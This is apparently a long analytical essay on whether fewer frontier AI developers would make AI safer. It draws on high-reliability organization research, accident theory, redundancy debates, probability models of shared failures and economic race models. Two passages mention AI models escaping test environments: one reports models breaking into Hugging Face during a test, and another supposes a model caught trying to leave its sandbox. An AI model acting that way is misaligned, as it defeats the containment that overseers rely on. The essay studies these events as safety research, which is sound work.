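A frontier AI developer could let any engineer pause a training run or delay a release, because waiting is usually safe. Switching off a model already in use is riskier, since hospitals and payment systems may depend on it. A mistaken shutdown would probably do little harm if they could move to another provider within minutes, but it might cause a widespread failure if nearly everyone relied on the same model. Consolidation could therefore make developers more reluctant to give junior staff the kind of authority that sailors have.

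A later paper turned the group's observations into a list that safety managers still use. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, were less interested in formal structure than in what people pay attention to, which they called collective mindfulness. It has five traits:

- Preoccupation with failure: people treat a small slip as a possible sign of a larger problem.
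- Reluctance to simplify interpretations: they keep several explanations open and distrust the convenient one.
- Sensitivity to operations: they know what is happening now, as well as what the plan says should be happening.
- Commitment to resilience: they prepare to contain and recover from the errors that get through.
- Underspecification of structures: they leave open who will handle a problem, so that it can go to the person who knows most. Later lists often call this deference to expertise.

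In 2018 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that, in high-risk uses, an AI system and the people around it must together work as a high-reliability organization. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues recommended the five traits to AI developers in a 2023 overview of catastrophic risks. These were proposals, and researchers would need the kind of access that the Navy gave the Berkeley group to find out how frontier developers actually behave. They could ask, for example, whether the most junior person watching OpenAI's July 2026 test, in which models broke into Hugging Face, could have stopped it without permission.

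### What a study of successes can show

Perrow worked mostly from accidents, and the Berkeley researchers had the opposite weakness because they studied only organisations with few of them. Roberts acknowledges that most research in the field still selects on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome the study is meant to explain. If every safe carrier cross-checks constantly, that may be why it is safe. But unsafe organisations might cross-check just as much, and nobody in the original project looked at whether they did.

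Even long observation may not reveal which practices matter. Roberts retells a story, probably invented, about an American artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched, and no one knew why. A veteran of the previous war eventually explained that the man was holding the horses, though the crew no longer had any. An AI developer that copied everything a carrier crew does might also copy some practices that serve no purpose.

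Perrow also accused the researchers of getting too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. This is a fair worry about researchers who spent weeks at sea as the Navy's guests. But he and other critics relied largely on documents written after something had gone wrong, and such documents contain little about the thousands of ordinary corrections that prevent accidents.

Aircraft carriers may not be especially safe. Dulac and colleagues quote an early test by Roberts, under which an organisation is highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not. They reply that almost any hazardous activity would pass, because one can imagine it failing every second. They prefer to compare accident rates over the same period of operation, and they write that the rate for carrier landings is high compared with many other high-risk activities.

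The researchers also studied parts of organisations. Flight operations are only part of a carrier's work, and a carrier is only part of the Navy. Pacific Gas and Electric provided the group with model cases, but Roberts later listed the explosion of a company gas pipeline in San Bruno, California, among examples of organisations failing to operate reliably. A frontier developer might likewise have an excellent team guarding its models' parameters and a careless one deciding what its agents may do. A merger could spread either team's habits through the combined company.

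Good habits may not last, either. In a 2003 article for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter, Roberts described how the American submarine Greeneville hit a Japanese fishing boat. The sonar operator and another technician had a duty to question their commanding officer's actions but did not. She judged that the submarine had gone from a high-reliability to a low-reliability organization within hours.

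Fieldwork can therefore show that people sometimes run dangerous operations well for years, and how they think they do it, but not how likely another organisation would be to succeed by copying them. According to Bourrier, the Berkeley group did not set out to give advice. Rochlin preferred the term "reliability-seeking" because "high-reliability" suggested a standard that an organisation could reach and then stop worrying about.

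### Conditions that these organizations enjoyed

Much of the later literature treats reliability as something managers can create from within, but Rochlin's criteria for high-reliability organizations, which Roberts reprints, also include external conditions. Society will not let such an organization continue its work unless it is safe, and will notice and criticize any lapse almost at once. The organization also cannot learn its main task by ordinary trial and error, because the first error might be its last. These conditions may explain much of these organizations' good record, so it matters which of them frontier AI developers share, and which would change if there were fewer developers.

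The Navy, air traffic control, and Pacific Gas and Electric all had secure funding. The first two received public money, and the third was a regulated utility that could recover its costs from its customers. They could therefore afford duplicate equipment and people whose main job was to watch others. Their funding had limits, as the shortened training period shows, but none of them had to persuade investors each year that they would grow. Frontier developers depend on investors who expect growth. Consolidation might help, because a company with a large, steady income can pay for idle capacity and long tests. But such a company might also decide not to. NASA hurried the space shuttle even without a domestic rival.

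The organisations that the Berkeley group studied faced little market competition. For example, no other firm could take over landings from the aircraft carrier Enterprise by handling them faster. Leveson and colleagues argue that these organisations could put safety first because it was a large part of their purpose, or at least seldom conflicted with it. The group studied the carriers in peacetime, when the main aim was training and a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. In wartime, the wider military operation may take priority over the carrier's own safety.

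If two AI companies merge and stop racing each other, their engineers may be free, as in peacetime, to wait for safer conditions. But a government that merged them to beat another country would put the new developer on a war footing. A developer without rivals can still face deadlines. Before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA gave employees screensavers that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station, while its managers maintained that safety came first.

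High-reliability organizations work under close outside scrutiny. Aircraft accidents and power cuts are hard to hide. American nuclear plants have permanent on-site government inspectors, and after Three Mile Island the industry also set up its own peer-review body. Frontier AI gets less scrutiny of this kind, and models that developers use only internally get the least. A model's error can also be mistaken for a customer's or go unnoticed.

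Three developers would be easier to inspect than thirty, and inspectors could get to know each one well. But consolidation would remove some of the people best able to criticise developers. Engineers at rival firms can test a competitor's model and understand what they find, and an employee who resigns over safety can look for another job in the field. A regulator overseeing a single developer would have no other company to compare it with, and would face the kind of powerful firm that Perrow expected to resist regulation.

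High-reliability organizations had long experience with a stable technology. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote in 1991 that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Leveson and colleagues regard this knowledge as the main reason the findings do not transfer to most industries. Aircraft carriers had changed only a few times in about 75 years, most of all when jets arrived, and air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years. Rochlin and colleagues give more weight to the changes. Crews had to learn to use jets, angled decks and new landing systems at sea, with no books on how to fit them together, although the Navy had decades to do it.

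The space shuttle never stabilized in this way. Dulac and colleagues report that it had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it. At any time, NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force, which allowed flights despite possible problems that engineers had not fully resolved. Frontier AI developers also replace their models often, and each new model may have abilities that they discover only through testing or use.

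A well-understood technology is the condition that frontier developers most clearly lack, and the one that changing the number of firms would do the least to provide. A sole developer would have more freedom to slow down, and every hour of use would add to experience with the same few models. But if it kept releasing new models at the old pace, most of that experience would soon be out of date.

The Navy shows that a single owner can have more than one design and way of working. No two carriers are quite alike, captains have considerable freedom, and rotating officers and chiefs spread what they have learned, often as "sea stories". A merged AI developer could similarly try to keep several semi-independent teams. In a fragmented sector, engineers who change jobs can also spread some lessons, although their employers may forbid them to discuss the most useful ones.

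### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The Berkeley researchers did not at first present themselves as Perrow's opponents. Bourrier credits the political scientist Scott Sagan with starting the dispute through his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. Sagan called the Berkeley view optimistic and Perrow's pessimistic, and tested both against the history of American nuclear weapons. This looked like a favourable case for the optimists, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and had avoided accidental nuclear war. But Sagan found so many close calls in the records that he largely sided with Perrow.

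One of his cases concerns a backup for the large radar at Thule, in Greenland, which the US Air Force relied on in the 1960s for warning of Soviet missiles. If commanders lost contact with the radar, they would not know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a communications line had failed, so the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying nearby whose crew could look at the base and report. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. On 21 January 1968, fire broke out on board, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

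Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had crashed into the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircrew who were supposed to tell them why. They would have expected a Soviet attack to look much the same. The bomber, which the Air Force had added to prevent a false alarm, could therefore have caused one.

Leveson and colleagues observe that a reader can take Sagan's cases as evidence of luck or of a robust system. At Thule, the bomber would have had to hit the radar to cause a false alarm, and commanders would then have had to misread the radar's silence and act on it to start a war. Perrow's supporters can argue that only chance kept the bomber away from the radar, while his opponents can argue that the bombs' design prevented a nuclear explosion and that other warning systems could have shown that no missiles were coming. The incident cannot settle the matter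 because it does not show how likely each further failure was.

The same difficulty affects reports of AI near misses. If a developer catches a model trying to leave its test environment, that could mean that the safeguards work or that they will eventually fail. A sector that reports many such events may simply be better at noticing them.

La Porte replied to Sagan in a 1994 article, "A Strawman Speaks Up". According to Bourrier, he denied that the two theories were rivals and suggested that the Berkeley research had followed on from Perrow's. His position is reasonable up to a point, since one can believe both that dangerous systems tend to fail and that some people are unusually good at delaying failure. Perrow, writing in the same journal, did not accept this view.

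In 1997, Jos Rijpma tried to connect the two theories, which he regarded as complementary. Under this approach, analysts examine how a safety measure changes a system's complexity and coupling. For instance, a second AI provider loosens a bank's coupling to its main supplier but adds complexity, so the bank is safer only if the first effect is larger. This is more useful than choosing one theory over the other, though it does not settle whether the bank is safer.

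### How extra guards can reduce security

Sagan returned to redundancy after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the facilities less secure and described three ways this might happen.

The first was common-mode error, in which one fault defeats all the backups. A security force has this problem if an added guard is a traitor who helps attackers get past the others. The loss of the shuttle Challenger is an engineering example. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, but cold weather affected both, so the second failed along with the first.

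Sagan's second mechanism was social shirking, in which people do less because they believe others will do the work. A guard who hears a noise, for example, may leave a colleague to investigate. The third mechanism was overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take greater risks and use up the added protection. Leveson and colleagues describe both common-mode error and overcompensation in the Challenger case, where the second O-ring helped persuade managers that the shuttle would survive a cold-weather launch.

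Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, accepted that these effects exist but doubted that they were as strong as Sagan's examples suggested. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each new guard lowers everyone's individual chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, tried milder assumptions, in which each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of what remains. The following figures give the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if their failures are otherwise independent:

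| Guards | Each new guard costs 15 points | Each new guard costs 15% | Each new guard costs 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, two guards are best and six are useless. With the 5% penalty, extra guards keep helping, although the gains soon become tiny. Bunn thought Sagan's version implausible because so many facilities employ large guard forces. But neither he nor anyone else outside government had data to show which version was right.

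Adding guards could also make each guard more effective. Bunn cited interviews in which guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if they had enough colleagues to have a chance of winning. With a large force, a plant can also require two people for critical tasks, and the force can withstand one traitor more easily than a force of five can. But Bunn also noted evidence that some plants had responded to the new rules with overtime and hasty hiring, which could make guards less effective in ways Sagan had not mentioned.

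Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that an argument is consistent, but how much real guards shirk still has to be measured. Bunn suggested using the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already stage. However, guards know when these exercises are happening, so they probably shirk less than usual.

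All three mechanisms could affect AI. Suppose a bank buys a model that its developer, an outside auditor and a software supplier have all tested. Each may have been less thorough because the others were also checking, and all may have used the same public test. The bank, reassured by three approvals, may then let the model authorize larger payments. If fewer companies were involved, responsibility would be clearer, which should reduce shirking between firms. Teams inside a large developer could still shirk in the same way, and outsiders would find it harder to see.

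A second provider is the form of redundancy that matters most for consolidation, and its value depends on why the first one fails. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, divides related failures into those where one failure causes another and those with a common external cause. If two providers rent space in the same data centre, a power cut there could stop both. They could avoid that by using separate buildings. But if one provider fails and its customers all switch to the other at once, the extra load may make the second fail too, even if the two share no infrastructure. Preventing this would take spare capacity, which is expensive and which a competitive market may not reward. The aircraft carriers had a similar policy of running units below their limits, but they were not expected to make a profit.

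### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson and colleagues thought that Perrow and the Berkeley group often had different kinds of failure in mind when they disagreed about redundancy. The group had seen redundancy work in loosely coupled operations, where it protected against occasional, unrelated slips such as a wrong engine setting. Perrow was worried about design mistakes in complex systems, which a backup with the same design does not correct. Similarly, a second copy of an AI model helps if a server breaks, but it will repeat the first copy's errors in following a customer's instructions.

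Their larger criticism was that both schools confused reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it meets its specification for as long as it should, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that runs without interruption while poisoning its neighbours is reliable but unsafe. A plant that never opens is safe, even though it produces nothing.

The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, crashed in 1999 although every part worked as specified. As its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals, which engineers knew was normal. The software, as specified, treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still above the surface. More reliable legs or software would not have prevented the crash, because the designers needed to notice how the two would interact.

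The distinction between reliability and safety matters when people compare AI providers. A large provider may be more reliable than a small one, with fewer interruptions, because it can afford more data centres and engineers. But if its model has a dangerous flaw, those data centres will serve the flawed model to more customers without interruption. An outage can even be safer if it stops an agent that is about to delete the wrong records.

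Leveson and colleagues also apply the point to decisions by separate organisations. They cite an analysis of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could seem sensible to the person making it, but none of these people knew how their decisions would combine.

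AI supply chains divide decisions in a similar way. A provider might make its model more persistent at long tasks, a software firm might let the model move money, and a bank might drop a manual check that had rarely found anything. Each change could pass its own tests even if the combination were dangerous. A company that owned both the model and the payment software would have a better chance of spotting the danger, which is a reason for one company to own several layers of the supply chain. It is a much weaker reason to have fewer developers, because several competing developers could each own those layers.

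## Probability models of independent and shared failures

Sagan and Bunn's dispute about guards was partly about the arithmetic of how several people's failures combine. The same arithmetic applies to AI providers. It can show what would follow from a given failure rate and which assumptions matter most, but it cannot show how often providers will fail.

### One, three or ten providers

Suppose N providers divide the market equally, and each has a 2% chance per year of a serious failure that affects every deployment relying on that provider. The 2% is illustrative, since nobody has the data to estimate the real figure. Suppose also that the providers fail independently, so one provider's failure makes another's no more or less likely.

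On average, these failures hit 2% of deployments a year, however many providers there are. A single provider rarely fails, but its failures affect every deployment. Ten providers have ten times as many failures on average, but each failure affects only a tenth of the deployments.

Suppose each of N providers runs an equal share of deployments and has an independent 2% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one provider fails is 1 − 0.98^N, which rises with every provider added. The chance that more than half of deployments fail in the same year falls steeply, from 2% with one provider to about 0.12% with three, where at least two must fail (3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³).

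| Providers | Average share of deployments hit | At least one provider fails | More than half of deployments fail |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 5.9% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 2% | 18.3% | about 1 in 80 million |

If each provider is equally careful in both cases, ten providers would be about nine times as dangerous as one when any single failure could cause a catastrophe (the weakest-link kind), but more than a million times safer when a catastrophe required more than half of deployments to fail (the threshold kind).

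These results also depend on equal market shares. If one of the ten providers served 60% of deployments, its failure alone would affect more than half of deployments, and the chance of that would go back up to 2%.

The results also depend on the assumption that a catastrophe requires losing half of deployments. If losing a quarter were enough, any one failure among three providers would cause a catastrophe, and the chance would be 5.9%, compared with 2% for a single provider. With ten providers, three would have to fail, and the chance would drop to about 0.09%. Breaking up a monopoly could therefore increase the risk at first and reduce it only after the sector had become quite fragmented.

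The calculation also counts two failures as simultaneous if one happens in January and the other in November. Independent failures that lasted a few days would overlap much less often than the table suggests. Backups would reduce the harm further. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most application developers keep "hot backups" with other providers, ready to take over. These help when a model stops responding, but not when it keeps running but gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

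### A cause that reaches every provider

The figure of one in 80 million is not credible because it depends entirely on the assumption that failures are independent, which leaves out the common-mode errors that Sagan described. Engineers who assess nuclear plants have the same problem with backup pumps, because a single flood could disable them together.

The beta-factor model, from nuclear reliability engineering, is a simple correction for this. It attributes a fraction β of each unit's failure probability, p, to a common cause that disables every unit, and the rest to causes that affect each unit separately. If β is 30%, another illustrative figure, each provider's 2% consists of a 0.6% chance of a shared failure and a 1.4% chance of a failure of its own.

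| Providers | At least one provider fails | More than half fail, if independent | More than half fail, with 30% shared |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.12% | 0.66% |
| 10 | 13.7% | about 1 in 80 million | 0.60% |

The probability that all providers fail cannot drop below 0.6%, because the shared cause is equally likely however many providers there are, and it makes all of them fail. Adding providers reduces only the probability that they all fail by coincidence, which contributes just 0.06 percentage points with three providers. Going from one provider to three therefore brings almost all the available benefit.

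Getting below the floor requires addressing the shared cause itself. If that reduced β from 30% to 15%, three providers would have a 0.39% chance of simultaneous failure. With β at 30%, no number of providers could bring the chance that low.

Shared causes have the opposite effect on weakest-link catastrophes. They lower the chance that at least one of ten providers fails in a given year from 18.3% to 13.7%, because more of the failures happen together and fewer years contain any. If one escaped model could do all the damage, it would be slightly better for the providers to fail in the same years.

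Nobody knows β for frontier AI. A cloud outage is an obvious common cause, but similarities between the models are harder to see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may therefore share vulnerabilities. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, the failures of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company. If that holds outside the simulation, β could rise as models improve, even if the number of providers stays the same.

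The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause stops every provider, when in practice it may stop two and leave a third running. More elaborate versions allow for such partial failures, but they need estimates of how often each combination of providers fails, and the AI industry has even less data on that.

### How much worse each provider could become

The calculations so far use the same 2% failure rate for each provider, regardless of how many rivals it has. More competition might raise that rate by giving developers reasons to test less. How far could it rise before having several providers no longer protected against simultaneous failure?

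With three providers and 30% of failures shared, the break-even rate is about 5.3%. At that rate, more than half of deployments would fail together as often as they would with a single provider at 2%. With ten providers, the break-even rate rises only to about 6.7% because of the floor set by shared failures. If failures were independent, it would be about 8.4% for three providers and 25% for ten. Shared causes therefore remove most of a fragmented sector's margin for higher failure rates.

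Even at break-even, the three-provider sector would be worse by other measures. Failures would affect 5.3% of deployments in an average year, up from 2%, and the chance of at least one provider failing would be about 12%.

If any one failure could be catastrophic, each provider in a fragmented sector has to be much safer than a monopoly for the overall risk to be the same. To match a monopoly's 2% risk, each of three independent providers would need a failure rate of about 0.67%, and each of ten would need about 0.2%. Someone who favours many developers and fears an escaped model must therefore believe either that competition would make each developer far more careful, or that the others could contain the damage.

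### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Failures can coincide even without a shared data centre or any other common cause. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, explains why this happens in N-version programming. In this method, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. Engineers hoped this would make software safe enough for uses such as flight control, because separate teams would presumably make different mistakes.

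Eckhardt and Lee imagined drawing versions at random from everything that programmers might write. For each input x, they defined the intensity θ(x) as the proportion of those versions that would fail on it. Two randomly chosen versions both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

p² + the variance of θ,

where p is the average failure rate of one version. Independence would give p² alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and is positive otherwise. So versions whose authors never spoke to each other will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts. Two particular versions may still be lucky and fail on entirely different inputs.

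They illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another, 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but they land the same way slightly more often because they share the condition.

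The difference can be much larger for software. In one of their hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs caused no failures in any version, and even the hardest input caused only 10% of versions to fail. A single version failed about twice in 10,000 runs. If versions had failed independently, five would have brought the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but it took seventeen because some inputs were harder than others.

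The mathematics of majority voting also gives the chance that more than half of AI providers fail in a year, though customers do not usually put their questions to a vote among providers. Suppose each provider has a 1% chance of failing in nine years out of ten and an 11% chance in the remaining year, perhaps because many customers have started using agents for a task that current models handle badly. The average is 2%, and within any given year the providers fail independently. Compared with a constant 2% chance every year, this variation raises the chance that more than half fail from 0.12% to 0.36% with three providers, and from one in 80 million to about one in 40,000 with ten.

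More providers still help a lot in this example, because most of them get through even a hard year. But they stop helping if more than half of all possible versions would fail on some inputs, because adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely on those inputs. Eckhardt and Lee gave a case in which the failure rate could never fall below five in a million, however many versions engineers added. In another case, seven versions were best, and adding more made the system worse, though still better than a single version. The common cause in the beta-factor model is the extreme case, an input on which every version fails.

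Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data, so they had to invent their intensity figures. AI coding tools have since made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 48 AI-written versions of a program failed together more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

A gap in data that developers share can make an input hard for all their models. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) consider several firms, such as banks deciding on loans, whose models all learn from one dataset, and ask how likely the models are to all misjudge the same applicant. If each model has a 20% chance of misjudging an applicant, three models trained on separate datasets would all do so 0.8% of the time. With a shared dataset, that probability depends on where the error comes from.

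Some errors come from random choices made during training, and retraining with different choices may correct them. But if the shared data contain nobody from the applicant's small group, every model lacks the same evidence, and training more models on those data does not help. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data helps. The amount needed grows in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the chance of joint failure the firms will accept.

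The loan example is about unfairness to a qualified person whom every bank rejects, but the same reasoning applies to accidents. If several developers use the same medical records, and those records contain no cases of a rare drug reaction, all their models may recommend the drug to a patient it could kill.

### Worse decisions without any failure

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. Most warnings about monoculture involve a shock, such as a sudden change in the economy. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the evaluators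 make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second always gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own evaluator instead, it would get that evaluator's first choice unless its rival had already hired that person. This independent evaluation can benefit the firm more than the algorithm's extra accuracy, as long as the extra accuracy is small.

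The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice must still be better, on average, than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival then leaves better people behind. Under these conditions, however accurate the evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, although both would do better on average if neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

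The loss from sharing an algorithm may be small. In one example with three candidates, the average quality of the people hired was about 4% lower than with human evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected benefit was 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under some others it can help. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, both firms should use it.

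This result concerns the quality of ordinary decisions and gives little reason to expect more accidents. The second firm suffers because its rival has already hired the best candidate. Two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model do not compete for a correct diagnosis, so one hospital's use of the model does not worsen the other's answer. They do risk making the same mistake, but that is the shared-failure problem Eckhardt and Lee described.

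### The defence of monoculture

Raghavan later took a more favourable view of monoculture. He and Hedden examine several objections to it, mostly in hiring, and find none decisive. The best-known objection concerns fairness. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and others fear that if every employer uses the same algorithm, the people it rejects will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs does not depend on the algorithm. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. A candidate who comes second at one firm may also come first at the next, once the winner has left the pool.

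A single algorithm might still exclude a whole racial or other social group, and certainly would if every available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom. If no algorithm were that biased, a single one could not exclude a whole group, but several together still could, because people can miss out on jobs without coming last in any ranking. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when it comes from one algorithm.

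They take more seriously the objection that several independent algorithms can use more information than one. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared one algorithm of the same accuracy. But an ensemble that averaged the separate algorithms' estimates did slightly better than both. They also doubt that real algorithms would be independent, because the data used to train them often overlap. The more the algorithms' errors coincide, the less firms gain from having several.

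Separate algorithms also help people discover which options are good. Suppose that everyone chooses whichever of two options has done better so far. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, people who share all their information may abandon it for good. If they are split into groups that cannot see one another's results, at least one group is likely to keep trying it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to identify the better option. Similarly, in safety research, a sole developer that dropped a good method after a few disappointing trials might never return to it, while one of several developers might persist. However, Hedden and Raghavan note that a little deliberate experimentation, or some variety in what people want, can also keep people from abandoning the better option.

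Hedden and Raghavan's defence is persuasive for hiring but does not carry over to accidents. Their reply about exclusion works because someone else gets the job that a rejected candidate loses. The number of accidents is not fixed in this way. If a shared model makes one hospital give a patient the wrong dose, no patient elsewhere becomes safer. Hedden and Raghavan mention crop failure and computer security only as analogies, and they leave medicine to future work.

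An ensemble would not remove the danger of shared failure either. It can average out errors that differ between algorithms, but it will still fail on an input that most of them get wrong. And if one company supplies the ensemble to everyone, a fault in the software that combines the algorithms' answers could affect every customer, even if all the algorithms were working well.

### What these models take as given

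The calculations treat p and β as fixed, but both could change with the structure of the industry, and those changes could easily outweigh the effect of the number of providers. With three providers and β at 30%, for example, reducing each provider's failure rate from 2% to 1% would lower the chance of simultaneous failure from 0.66% to about 0.31%, a far larger reduction than adding any number of providers could achieve.

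The models also leave out learning. After one provider fails, the others may find and repair the same weakness, so a small failure this year could prevent a large one next year. A monopolist can also learn from its failures, but its first failure affects everyone.

Some accidents do not fit these calculations because no single provider has failed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats harm from interactions between different companies' agents as a separate kind of risk, such as when an agent at JP Morgan deals with one at Goldman Sachs. Each might follow its instructions correctly while the two together drive a price up or down. To estimate that risk, an insurer would need to know how the agents respond to each other, as well as how often each one fails.

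The least defensible assumption in the worked example is that a provider's failure rate would be 2% whether it had no rivals or nine. Much of the disagreement about consolidation is over whether competition makes developers more careless, a question that probability theory cannot settle.

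## Economic models of how the number of developers affects safety

Economists study whether competition makes developers careless by modelling a race. They specify what each developer gains by finishing first and what it loses in a catastrophe, then work out how much safety it would choose. Usually they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. A lone developer is the safest case in nearly all of these models. Results differ on whether a race among three or four developers is more dangerous than a race between two.

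### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI avoids disaster. The losers' safety levels make no difference because their AIs come too late.

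The maximum μ represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, a team gains one point by dropping every precaution, while skill can be worth up to ten. If μ is 0.1, a team without precautions will beat any fully careful team, however skilled. The enmity e represents how much a team minds losing. If e is 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

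Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Each team becomes more careless as the number grows because it is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose missing precautions matter.

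Lower enmity (e) and a higher μ both reduce the risk, while more information usually increases it. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team can set its safety level no higher than its lead over the runner-up divided by e, because otherwise the runner-up would cut its own safety and overtake it. In the two-team example, publishing capabilities raises the risk from 50% to 67%. With more teams, someone is more likely to be close behind the leader.

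More teams increase the risk, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, and having many teams makes a weak winner less likely. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3% when μ is 5, but raises it from 56% to 72% when μ is 1. Extra teams therefore help only when skill matters much more than risk-taking, in which case the race is already fairly safe.

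### Why two rivals could be worse than ten

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reaches a different conclusion about additional rivals. In his model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that destroys every developer. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions, so a developer with tighter ones gives up strength without making the world safer, and all the developers end up equally reckless. One of his examples is the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere but also knew that Germany might build one first.

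Suppose a developer would gain a tenth as much from winning as it would lose in a catastrophe, and a technology 10% stronger than a rival's has about 17 times the rival's odds of winning. Polborn's formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two developers, 32% with five and 21% with ten. A lone developer takes no risk because it wins anyway. The risk falls between two developers and ten because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide who wins when there are many rivals, while each developer would still lose everything in a catastrophe.

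These figures assume that the developers settle on the safest equilibrium. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium too, since no developer gains by being the only careful one. The result also requires that newcomers are no more reckless than the existing developers. If two developers gained a third rival that valued winning three times as highly as they did, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 42% to 65%. Each new entrant raises the chance that the race includes such a developer, which is a good reason to doubt that fragmentation would help even if Polborn's account of incentives is right.

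### The cost of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to quantify how much harder developers race when there are more of them. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers.

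Slower capability research gives safety researchers longer to learn before each more dangerous stage, but it also means more months of exposure to the models that already exist. In Gan's main scenario the extra learning matters more, so delay reduces the danger. The condition for a developer to accept a delay uses five quantities:

- N is the number of developers.
- V is the value of a month, meaning how much the total hazard over the takeoff period falls if every developer takes a month longer. A V of 1% means that the total falls by 0.01. (A total hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H).)
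- r is the monthly discount rate, or the cost of receiving profits a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
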